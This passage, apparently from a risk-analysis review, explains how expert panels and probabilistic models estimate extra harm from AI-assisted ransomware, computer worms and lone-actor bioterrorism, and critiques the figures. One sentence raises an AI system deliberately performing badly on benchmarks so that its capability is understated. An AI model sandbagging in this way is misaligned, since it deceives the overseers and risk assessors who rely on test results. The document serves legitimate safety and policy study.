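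The mean can be much further above the best guess if an expert thinks a step is unlikely but is very unsure. With α = 1.5 and β = 10.5, the best guess is 5% and the mean is 12.5%. For two such steps in a row, the mean chance of success is about six times the product of the best guesses. Analysts who multiply only the best guesses will underestimate the risk from attacks that experts consider difficult.

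Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution for numbers of attackers and amounts of money, which have no natural upper limit. It is a beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak at the best guess m. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. With a minimum of 20 criminal groups, a best guess of 50 and a maximum of 140, the mean is 60. The analysts choose a and b so that the curve matches the range the expert gave.

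The analysts then run a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that expert's curves. They can use the resulting distribution of annual harm to make statements such as "there is a 90% chance that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

The simulation estimates expected damage, so it accounts for what experts do not know but not for how much damage varies by chance from year to year. Suppose that of every 100 successful attacks, 99 cost $100,000 and one costs $10.1 million, for an average of $200,000. With 12 successes a year, the expected damage is $2.4 million, but about eight years in nine would bring $1.2 million and the remaining year at least $11 million. Murray and colleagues warn that their method is likely to underestimate the total risk when rare events do most of the harm, and they recommend modeling such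 events separately. This is the method's largest gap for studying catastrophes, because a catastrophe is a rare event that does most of the harm.

### When the parts move together

The formula for success is correct only if experts estimate the chance of completing each step for attackers who have completed the earlier ones. They can easily give the chance for attackers in general instead. Suppose half of the 200 attacks in the example come from skilled groups, whose chance of completing each step is one and a half times the average, and half from unskilled groups, whose chance is half the average.

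| Step | Skilled groups | Unskilled groups | All groups | Groups that got this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gain an administrator's rights | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Copy and encrypt the files | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Extract a ransom | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| All four steps | 0.304 | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.154 |

Most unskilled groups drop out early, so the groups that reach the later steps are mostly skilled and mostly succeed. The true chance of success is 0.154, which means about 31 successes a year, but an analyst who multiplied the averages for all groups would predict 12.

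One remedy is to give the attacker's skill its own node in the Bayesian network, with arrows to all the steps it affects. If nobody can name the common cause, statisticians can use a copula, a function that links several distributions without changing any of them individually. Murray and colleagues left out copulas to keep their cyber models simple.

Experts' errors can be correlated in the same way. Suppose the columns for skilled and unskilled groups were instead the answers of two experts, one alarmed and one relaxed. Their answers never differ by more than a factor of three on any step, but the alarmed expert's imply 61 successes a year and the relaxed expert's imply fewer than one, a factor of 81 apart. If the analysts averaged the two experts' answers at each step, they would get 12 successes and hide the disagreement. The simulation therefore draws all its values from one expert at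 a time, which keeps both views in the result and gives a mean of about 31.

However, the method assumes that an expert's errors on different steps are uncorrelated. The pipe-break panel's analysts assumed the opposite, and the true correlation is probably somewhere in between.

Some errors could affect every expert and every step. If a benchmark understates what an AI system can do, because the testers did not try hard enough or the system deliberately performed badly, all the estimates that depend on it will be too low. In the example, underestimating every step by a sixth would cut the predicted harm in half. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh any other quantity if they included it in their network.

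Another reason to expect correlation, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that AI abilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But modeling these correlations takes a lot of work, since five quantities form 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten quantities form 45. Experts would have to judge these correlations too, and a poor estimate of a correlation may be worse than none. The main factors can also be correlated. More people would presumably attack if attacks succeeded more often, but Murray and colleagues do not model this link.

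### Two other designs

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a network with a different purpose. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) aims to identify when an AI system poses more risk than society should tolerate. The researchers object that most companies compare a new model with the AI that is already available. If each new model adds only 10% to the expected harm, eight models in a row will more than double it. SaferAI's baseline without AI avoids this problem, at least while analysts can still find out what attackers would achieve without AI.

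The Berkeley design starts from a threshold stated in words, such as AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. The researchers break this into variables, using the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Some variables describe the attack, such as how credible the message is and how skilled the sender is, while others describe the defense, such as how often email filters catch the message and how quickly defenders adapt. Each variable has a few possible states, each with a probability, and the final result could be the probability of each risk level, from low, medium and high to intolerable.

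An experiment by Heiding and colleagues, cited by Jackson and colleagues, shows why defenses belong in the network. In 2024, fully automated AI phishing got 54% of recipients to click, as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If both figures held in practice, 1,000 AI-written messages would get 540 clicks with no filter and about 15 if that model filtered them first. Attackers would adapt and many organizations would have no such filter, so the right number lies between the two, but an analyst cannot work out where from a measurement of the AI's persuasiveness. SaferAI's experts are supposed to take defenses into account when they estimate each step, but in the Berkeley network a reader can see the assumption and change it.

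Analysts can also use the network to reason backward from an effect to its likely cause, such as from a failed pump to poor maintenance. If half of all phishing messages came from AI and the click rates above applied, a clicked message would have an 82% chance of being AI-written. Analysts could use the same procedure to estimate which combination of abilities and weak defenses would most likely have caused a threshold to be crossed.

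The Berkeley researchers present Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative to a network that usually needs historical data. SaferAI combines the two by running a simulation on expert estimates within a network. A greater obstacle is that the Berkeley network is only an illustration and doesn't estimate the risk. Its designers found plenty of information about phishing, but no standard way to convert AI test results into probabilities. SaferAI uses expert judgment for that conversion.

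Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, worry more about overlooking a danger than about measuring one precisely. Their assessors work through a classification of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could harm, rather than studying a few attacks in depth. They imagine each item at the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from a system that does something dangerous well and from one that fails at something important. They also trace each path forward from its cause, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm, as in a fault tree.

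A typical calculation has only three factors: the probabilities that the AI system has a capability, that someone misuses that capability if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. Assessors place the result in a likelihood band, and most of these bands span a factor of ten. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money and other kinds of harm. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

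Assessors who use bands don't have to claim to know whether a probability is 3% or 4%, but the combined levels are crude. A one-in-five chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-20,000 chance of 500 million deaths both receive level 7, although the expected number of deaths is 200 in the first case and 25,000 in the second.

Wisakanto and colleagues also tell teams to keep the highest estimate that remains after discussion, and to report the highest risk level among all scenarios. This guards against complacency, but the result is no longer a best estimate, and it does not rise with the number of scenarios. Ten independent scenarios with a probability of 0.5% each give almost a 5% chance that at least one will happen. That total belongs in a higher risk band than any of the ten, but the team would still report the lower band. This method is therefore better suited to finding scenarios to study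 more closely than to estimating how often catastrophes would occur. A team could use it to list the scenarios that SaferAI's method starts from.

### Steps or wholes

All three designs assume that people judge the parts of a risk better than the whole. The alternative is to tell experts everything known about an AI system and ask how much damage it will do in a year.

Experts who answer that question can consider any factor they think is decisive. They might consider whether more attackers will appear once attacks become profitable, whether defenders will use the same AI to repair their software, or whether governments will step in when losses mount. A product of four quantities includes only the factors the organizers chose. Experts can also use much more information than a benchmark score, which may be a poor predictor of what a new system will do when criminals use it.

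Multiplying the estimates can also hide disagreement. If experts agree on every step but would give very different totals, they must disagree about how the steps combine or what the organizers left out, neither of which they were asked about. The published range will look narrow because it reflects only the organizers' model. Seismic panels would include the rival models as branches of a logic tree, but SaferAI's method has no branches for them.

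Narrow questions let experts estimate only the quantities they know about. An expert on breaking into networks may have no idea how many criminal groups exist or what a ransom costs a company. Unlike a single total, separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which helps people decide what to defend and what to measure next. They also make disagreements easier to locate. Two people who disagree about total damage may be picturing different attackers and victims, and a precise question about one step makes this less likely.

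That last advantage is uncertain. Murray and colleagues themselves point out that experts may imagine different ways of carrying out a narrow step, so their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody had in mind and that could not happen. A question about a larger step avoids this, because everyone estimates the same outcome however they think the attacker would reach it. Experts may also know from experience how often a larger step succeeds, including by routes that no analyst would have listed.

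Psychologists and decision analysts have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which an event's probability depends on background conditions. People estimate the probability under each condition, and the analyst takes a weighted average, in which random errors tend to cancel. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out mathematically how random errors in the parts carry over to the whole, and when decomposition should help. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, compared decomposed estimates with direct ones in an experiment and found an advantage for decomposition.

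Errors accumulate when factors are multiplied, and the ransomware example has seven factors. Suppose an expert's direct estimate of annual harm is typically wrong by a factor of 10. If errors in the seven factors are independent and equally large, decomposition gives a better answer only if the typical error in each is below a factor of about 2.4. If all the errors run in the same direction, each must be below about 1.4. Experts might be that accurate on a step for which they have incident data, but they are unlikely to be on the number of criminal groups that a future AI system would attract. The experiments therefore give only limited support to long chains like SaferAI's.

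The success of the *Reactor Safety Study* is not a close precedent either, because Rasmussen's team had failure records for many of the pumps and valves and could use them by splitting the accident into steps. For AI-assisted attacks, most of the numbers come from experts whether or not analysts split the attack into steps, so splitting helps mainly for steps that have their own data.

Researchers can ask the same experts to estimate both the individual steps and the total, as a study of AI-assisted computer worms did. They can then treat a large gap between the experts' total and the total calculated from the steps as a sign that the model lacks something the experts consider important. Researchers can also build several models with different structures. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement among such models on which defense helps most may matter more for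 decisions than agreement on the amount of damage. For example, two models could produce estimates of $2 million and $30 million in annual harm and still rank the same defense first.

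## What have panels found about AI-assisted cyberattacks?

Before trying to estimate damage, SaferAI tested its method on one step of one attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that breaks into a large American company by deceiving an employee. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group was to create and install working malware. Forecasters in another study had put the probability at 25% without AI.

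The experts inferred the effect of AI from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks taken from hacking contests. Contest records show how long the fastest human team took on each task, which serves as a measure of difficulty. The researchers picked five tasks that had taken from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts for the probability of success if that was the hardest task the group's AI model could solve.

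The exercise took two hours online. For each task, participants had 15 minutes to read the description, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it. The pipe-break panelists, by comparison, each spent a day with interviewers. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven finished. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

The researchers split the participants into two groups to keep the discussions small. The table shows the final estimates of the five experts whose answers to every question appear in the published data.

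| Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The average answer for the hardest task is 58%, but nobody gave an answer between 38% and 70%.

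Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that contest tasks are tidy and isolated, while real malicious software has to cope with many connected problems at once. Discussion within each group may have pushed members toward these positions, which is what the pipe-break staff feared when they interviewed people separately. But the groups already differed in their first answers to the 42-minute task, before anyone had discussed it. Five people are too few to tell whether the discussions or the choice of members caused the difference.

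This disagreement is about what success on contest tasks means, so more of these tasks would not settle it. Murray and colleagues recommended measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example in controlled trials. They also found that the question had been too vague. Participants wanted to know how good the company's defenses were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

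### Nine experts on ransomware

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts about a full scenario, and nine took part. This was a convenience sample, and people who expect AI to matter may have been more willing to take part.

The scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people with about $1 million in resources. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt the files, and demand a ransom. The panel followed the IDEA protocol and estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave 50 best guesses in each of two rounds. The researchers put only one of their nine scenarios to a human panel because suitable experts are scarce and the work takes a long time.

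The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about the probability of completing a step. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while there is no such limit on how many groups might start attacking companies. The baseline chance of completing every technical step was 6.4%. The panel considered AI's effect on five of those steps, and even if AI made all five certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only ninefold, to about 58%.

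The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges on questions where they were further from the group's average. An expert who knows their view is unusual might be expected to state more uncertainty. A rank correlation of 1 would mean an expert's ranges always widened with distance from the group, and 0 would mean no relationship. The nine experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some took little account of their disagreement with the others. These correlations don't measure accuracy, because an expert who disagrees with the group may be right.

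Two sets of answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for one quantity at all five levels of AI ability. An interviewer could have asked both experts what they meant, and the NRC added interviewers to its pipe study after its pilot had similar problems. In a panel of nine, each expert supplies a ninth of the values in the simulation, so one misreading can noticeably change the result.

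The experts' reasons are at least as informative as their estimates. Several argued that the main barrier to new groups is not technical, because criminals who rent out ransomware want deposits and a reputation from their customers, which AI does not provide. Others thought newcomers could manage without these suppliers. Experts also reasoned that AI could increase the number of attacks by automating the most time-consuming technical work, but that a group that attacks more often also attracts more attention.

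Estimates for breaking into the network stayed flat across the easier benchmark tasks and then jumped, in some cases to nearly 100%. Estimates for encrypting the files followed a similar pattern. Persuading the victim to pay was among the steps the experts disagreed about most, because they did not know whether a model good at programming would also be good at negotiating. About 30% of victims pay when attackers don't use AI, and the decision often depends on company policy and whether backups exist.

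If the experts are right, AI would remove technical obstacles first and leave criminals limited by their contacts, their willingness to take risks and their victims' willingness to pay. The last limit only partly protects victims, because a company that refuses to pay still bears the cost of recovery. In the baseline, recovery accounts for $650,000 of the roughly $815,000 that a successful attack costs the victim on average.

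When the researchers combined the panel's answers, the mean increase in damage was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values. A minority of very high values therefore accounted for much of the expected damage. As with the seismic panels, the mean may largely reflect the views of the most pessimistic experts.

### Nine scenarios

The same study estimated damage in eight other scenarios, ranging from amateurs redirecting a company's invoices to sabotage of electric utilities and espionage by a leading state. With AI at the level of late 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose again when the researchers assumed an AI model that could reliably solve every task in the study's two benchmarks.

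At least eight of these nine results are based on answers from a language model rather than people. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. On the scenario that both the model and the human panel answered, the model predicted much smaller increases in damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and offer the results as a starting point for criticism.

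The largest increase at the late-2025 level was in amateur phishing, where AI can write personalized messages and collect information about targets. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. The number of attackers, the probability of success and the damage per attack each mattered most in some scenarios and little in others, but attempts per attacker were never the main cause of the change.

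Expected damage fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage. The language model's rationale was that AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall comes from narrower uncertainty ranges in its estimates. Suppose the baseline for the number of attacking groups is most likely 10, but could be as low as 0 or as high as 70. Under the PERT distribution, the mean is about 18. If the most likely value stays at 10 but the range narrows to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. Expected damage then drops by almost half, without any argument that there would be fewer attackers. The researchers saw this kind of narrowing in both scenarios, so these results are poor evidence that AI hinders espionage.

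The late-2025 level is an approximation. Besides Cybench, the study used BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The best system with published results had found five of the 47 flaws, and three of the five were in the half the researchers ranked as harder. The experts had estimated the effect of a system that can solve every task up to some level, so the researchers had to convert this uneven record into a single level. They treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the others. They also note that the published scores left out newer models, so attackers probably had better AI than the calculation assumed.

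The dollar estimates are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. For ransomware against small companies, the language model's answers gave a 90% range for expected annual damage of $9 million to $1.7 billion with late-2025 AI and $30 million to $2.9 billion with the more capable AI, so the two ranges largely overlap.

### Computer worms

Ransomware does its damage through many separate attacks. A single worm, a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself, can do billions of dollars of damage, though such attacks are rarer. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization, studied worms that destroy or encrypt data. The paper estimates that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. With modest changes, either might have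 caused about $100 billion.

Both worms relied on methods that the US National Security Agency had developed for breaking into computers. A group leaked these methods in April 2017, and both attacks followed within about two months. Halstead and Righetti infer that the hardest part of such an attack is finding an "elite exploit", their term for a way into widely used software that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. Their respondents broadly agreed, and many thought finding one was at least ten times harder than anything else an attacker would have to do. The panel therefore considered what would happen if AI made this part easier.

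Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026. Between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) answered each wave. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which access to the best models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In the second world, anyone could download these models, which had no safeguards.

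The researchers first estimated the risk with a step model, which combines how many attackers are capable of such an attack, how willing they are to launch one, and how much damage it would do. In this model, the AI capability raised expected damage by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also asked respondents to estimate the total risk directly. With the AI capability, the median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

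The first section's formula converts such a probability into a frequency. If NotPetya was the only worm to do $10 billion of damage in the 26 years from 1998 to 2023, the chance of such an attack in any one year is about 4%. Tripling that chance gives 11%, or about one attack every eight years. This illustration uses a crude count, not the panel's figures, and assumes the historical record is a fair guide.

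The step model covers damage from only the first major attack of the year, while the direct question covers damage from all of them. A higher answer to the direct question therefore does not prove that the model lacks an important factor.

Halstead and Righetti report that their own estimate of the risk was of the same order of magnitude as those of the median expert and the median superforecaster. Respondents disagreed sharply about the factors behind the risk, especially how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. People can disagree about these factors and still reach similar totals if their differences offset each other. One person might think that 100 groups are capable and that each has a 0.1% chance of attacking in a given year, while another might think that only 10 are capable but that each has a 1% chance. Both expect one attack in ten years,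 but they would disagree about which groups to watch and what an AI model adds.

The agreement on totals is weaker evidence than it looks because respondents had read an earlier version of the report, including the researchers' reasoning and the same two historical attacks, before they answered. Group medians can also agree even when individuals within each group disagree. Halstead and Righetti describe their numbers as guides to the order of magnitude, which seems right for a panel of this size.

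They also asked about two policies. Companies could keep the models on their own servers with safeguards, or give trusted defenders access four months before release. The median respondent expected either policy to reduce the risk compared with unrestricted release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

### What the panels agree on

In all three studies, most experts thought AI would help attackers, and would help more as it solved harder problems. The size of the effect is hard to compare across the studies because the pilot covered a single step, the ransomware panel estimated the annual damage from one type of crime, and the worm panel considered a capability that no publicly available model was then known to have.

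All the estimates are also conditional on AI reaching a certain level and attackers being able to use it freely. To get a frequency, an analyst must also estimate how likely that is. In the worm example, the chance of a $10 billion attack is 4% without such AI and 11% with it, so a 40% chance that unrestricted AI of this kind is available all year would give about a 7% chance of an attack. The worm panel's median superforecaster expected AI to reach that level in 2029 and its median expert in 2031, but Halstead and Righetti think these forecasts already look too late.

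The ransomware estimates also leave out better defenses. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. This assumption may be true for small companies, but it makes the estimates less useful if software makers use the same models to find and fix flaws.

The three panels are also not independent. At least three participants in the pilot also coauthored the nine-scenario report, and Halstead and Righetti thank two of those three for help with the worm study. Few people know both AI and cyberattacks well, and a mistaken assumption they share could appear in all three studies.

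### How much cybercrime is there without AI?

Criminals do not publish their failed attacks and companies often hide the successful ones, so analysts have to guess much of the baseline. In the ransomware scenario, it is the product of four numbers:

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year.

The analysts started their count of the groups with one large ransomware operation that had about 190 affiliated groups or individuals, then guessed how many the other operations had, for a total of 700. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those 200 attacked companies like the ones in the scenario, that 40% of the groups attacking such companies both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the groups that did both broke in by the route being modeled. This leaves about 10 groups, with a stated 90% range from 1 to 40.

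The estimate of the number of attacks is no more reliable. The analysts estimated 150 attacks a year per group from the staff time an attack requires, 350 from counts of known victims, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay motivated. They chose 200, with an upper limit of 500. But the two larger figures are based on a technical success rate of 10%, while the analysts' own model gives 6.4%. Using 6.4% raises those figures to about 550 and 625, both above the upper limit.

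Estimates of the damage per attack come from surveys, whose results differ from one another and from year to year. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose from $1.8 million in 2023 to $2.8 million in 2024, then fell to $1.5 million in 2025. If AI had raised damages by a third in that last year, nobody could have detected the increase from these figures.

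The analysts compared their result with outside data. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as those in the scenario, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. This gives some support to the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the scenario.

If the baseline assumes 10 groups and there are really 30, the damage with and without AI is three times as high as estimated, but the ratio between the two stays the same. A poor baseline can therefore still be used to find which attacks AI makes relatively worse, provided that it did not influence the experts' answers, but not to compare the damage with a limit in dollars.

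The same problem affects cybercrime as a whole. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 published estimates, which run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Some come from security vendors, which have a reason to make the problem look large. GovAI's own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Roughly $200 billion of that is losses to individuals, $200 billion is losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion is additional spending on defense. The first two figures extrapolate American and British victim surveys to the whole world. The total excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

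Some AI companies treat $100 billion of additional damage as a reason for stronger safeguards. The increase in cybercrime damage needed to reach that threshold depends on the baseline: 100% if the baseline is $100 billion, 20% if it is $500 billion, and 10% if it is $1 trillion. Even if a panel estimated the percentage increase perfectly, a company that didn't know the baseline could still be unsure whether it had crossed its threshold.

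Loss figures are also too uncertain to test the panels' predictions. The ransomware scenario accounts for about one five-thousandth of GovAI's total, so even a tenfold increase would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in that total. GovAI concludes that data on damages cannot be used to detect gradual increases caused by AI directly. It suggests looking for AI-written code in malware samples, monitoring criminal forums for discussion of AI tools, and tracking changes in whom fraud operations hire.

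## What have panels found about AI-assisted biological attacks?

The cyber panels could start from a record of real incidents, though a poor one. No terrorist has caused an epidemic, so estimates for biological attacks have to start from comparisons and judgment. GovAI's estimate uses a simpler model than SaferAI's, with six parameters.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how often one person, or a very small group, would engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The estimate excludes states, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person. Experts have long disputed whether probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) suits terrorism, and Righetti presents the model as a supplement to qualitative work.

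### Six parameters

Expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalization × escalation × deaths per epidemic

Righetti applies the first four parameters separately to people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.

| Parameter | Meaning | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
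|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | People with this education who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | Share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Radicalization | People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
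| Escalation | Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths | Average toll of such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's summary tables mislabel operational success as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The main text defines it as the share who succeed, which matches the figures, since 33,000 PhDs pass the laboratory step and 22,000 of them remain after the operational step. The value for the other two groups appears as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places.

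The evidence is best for the first and last steps in the chain. Righetti estimated the number of actors by scaling up American degree statistics, and took the death toll from records of natural pandemics.

For laboratory success he had published estimates, interviews and rough comparisons, such as how often surgeons make mistakes. The interviewees ranged from people who thought even a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty to people who thought most novices could succeed with online resources. He also drew on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

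Operational success covers obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. One database lists 48 attempts by individuals to acquire biological agents as weapons, of which 10 succeeded. At the other extreme, 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. Righetti set his estimates higher than these comparisons suggest for people in general because people who pass the first step are probably better than average at the rest, like the skilled groups in the ransomware example.

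The radicalization estimate has the weakest support. Righetti's team found about two people in 30 years who might have pursued an epidemic had they been able to. He also used plots to kill American presidents as a rough guide to how often people attempt something so extreme. Survey respondents gave far higher figures, between 1 and 100 per million a year for biology PhDs. Righetti suspected that some had misread the question, and treated their answers as an upper bound. He may be right, but using 1 per million for PhDs instead of 0.3 would nearly triple the baseline risk.

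The escalation estimate is the hardest to check. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. This gives 16%, which he rounds to about 20%. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts and withheld details for security reasons. The survey was little help because its respondents split into two groups on whether a suitable virus exists.

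### What AI changes

Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI crosses two thresholds and that no new safeguards are added. The first threshold is that AI enables an additional 10% of people with STEM bachelor's degrees to make an influenza virus within three months in a controlled trial. The second is that a panel of judges gives the attack plans such people produce with AI an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

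He raises the chance of laboratory success to 40% for people with PhDs, 11% for those with STEM bachelor's degrees and 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the radicalization rate for the last two groups, because more people might try if they expected to succeed.

| Group | Capable people, baseline | Attacks per 1,000 years, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Attacks per 1,000 years, with AI |
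|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 6.0 | 40,000 | 12 |
| STEM bachelors | 52,000 | 1.6 | 572,000 | 34 |
| Others | 52,000 | 0.5 | 520,000 | 10 |
| Total | 124,000 | 8.1 | 1.1 million | 57 |

One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual probability of such an epidemic is about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's simulation, which also accounts for uncertainty in each parameter, gives 0.15% without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1.0% with it (0.15% to 13%).

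PhDs account for about three quarters of the attacks in the baseline and a fifth with AI. The number of capable people rises faster than the number of attacks because most of the people AI makes capable belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack.

The estimate depends heavily on several assumptions that no test of an AI system could settle. Without the assumed doubling of the radicalization rate, the probability with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so that assumption accounts for nearly half the increase. If operational success for the two less qualified groups were 50%, the figure given in one place in the text, the probability with AI would be about 2%.

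Applying the trial's result to the model is also doubtful, because participants in a trial have a laboratory, a budget and a reason to stay for three months. Righetti uses case studies of terrorists, and even data on dieters and New Year's resolutions, to estimate that only about a third of attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three. A gain of 10 percentage points among those who continue would then be a gain of about three points among all who start, unless the most persistent attackers benefit much more. Righetti still adds the full 10 points to the success rate of attackers with a STEM bachelor's degree.

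In a second scenario, AI also helps find more dangerous viruses. The annual probability rises slightly further, to 1.3%, but median expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because the epidemics are deadlier.

### Why the medians do not multiply

For the baseline, Righetti's table lists a probability of 0.15%, a death toll of 2.5 million and 2,000 expected deaths a year. Multiplying the first two figures gives 3,750 rather than 2,000 because the toll is a mean, while the probability and expected deaths are medians from the simulation.

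Even multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the product. Suppose the frequency of an epidemic is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 in 1,000 per year, and its toll is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 million deaths, whatever the frequency. The medians are 2 in 1,000 and 2 million, which multiply to 4,000 deaths a year, but the median of the nine possible combinations is 9,000. Means do multiply correctly when the inputs are independent. Here the means are 4 in 1,000 and 4 million, and their product, 16,000, is also the mean of the nine combinations.

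The mean is the relevant figure for a decision about expected harm, as in the pipe-break example. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths in the baseline runs from 146 to 35,000 a year. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about 8,000 deaths a year, or about four times its median. The same calculation for the main AI scenario gives a mean of nearly 60,000, compared with a median of 14,000.

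Righetti values the increase in the medians, 12,000 deaths, at about $100 billion a year. The increase in the means would come to over $400 billion. A company with a threshold of $100 billion would therefore be on the borderline by the median and far over it by the mean. But the mean is less stable because it depends on the worst epidemics. Most of the average death tolls Righetti derived from different sources were between 1 million and 4.5 million, and these fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he excluded epidemics with more than 100 million deaths.

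### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to read a draft and spend about five hours on their own estimates. They gave a range for each parameter, saw what the model implied, and then gave an overall judgment, which could differ from the model's result. Afterward they read a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

Their median probability was 0.1% a year without AI (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%), somewhat below Righetti's. The experts among them thought AI would make 350,000 people capable, far fewer than Righetti's 981,000.

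As in the worm study, this agreement is weak support, because the reviewers had already read the author's figures and reasons. The reviewers also disagreed widely in ways the medians don't show, and some of their 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. The group medians do not describe any one person's view either. The experts' median probability tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This can happen because a different person may give the middle answer to each question.

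Some reviewers objected to the structure. One wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Another did not know how to estimate operational success for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, because the two were "too intertwined". Five doubted that this parameter was useful.

### Sixty-eight forecasters

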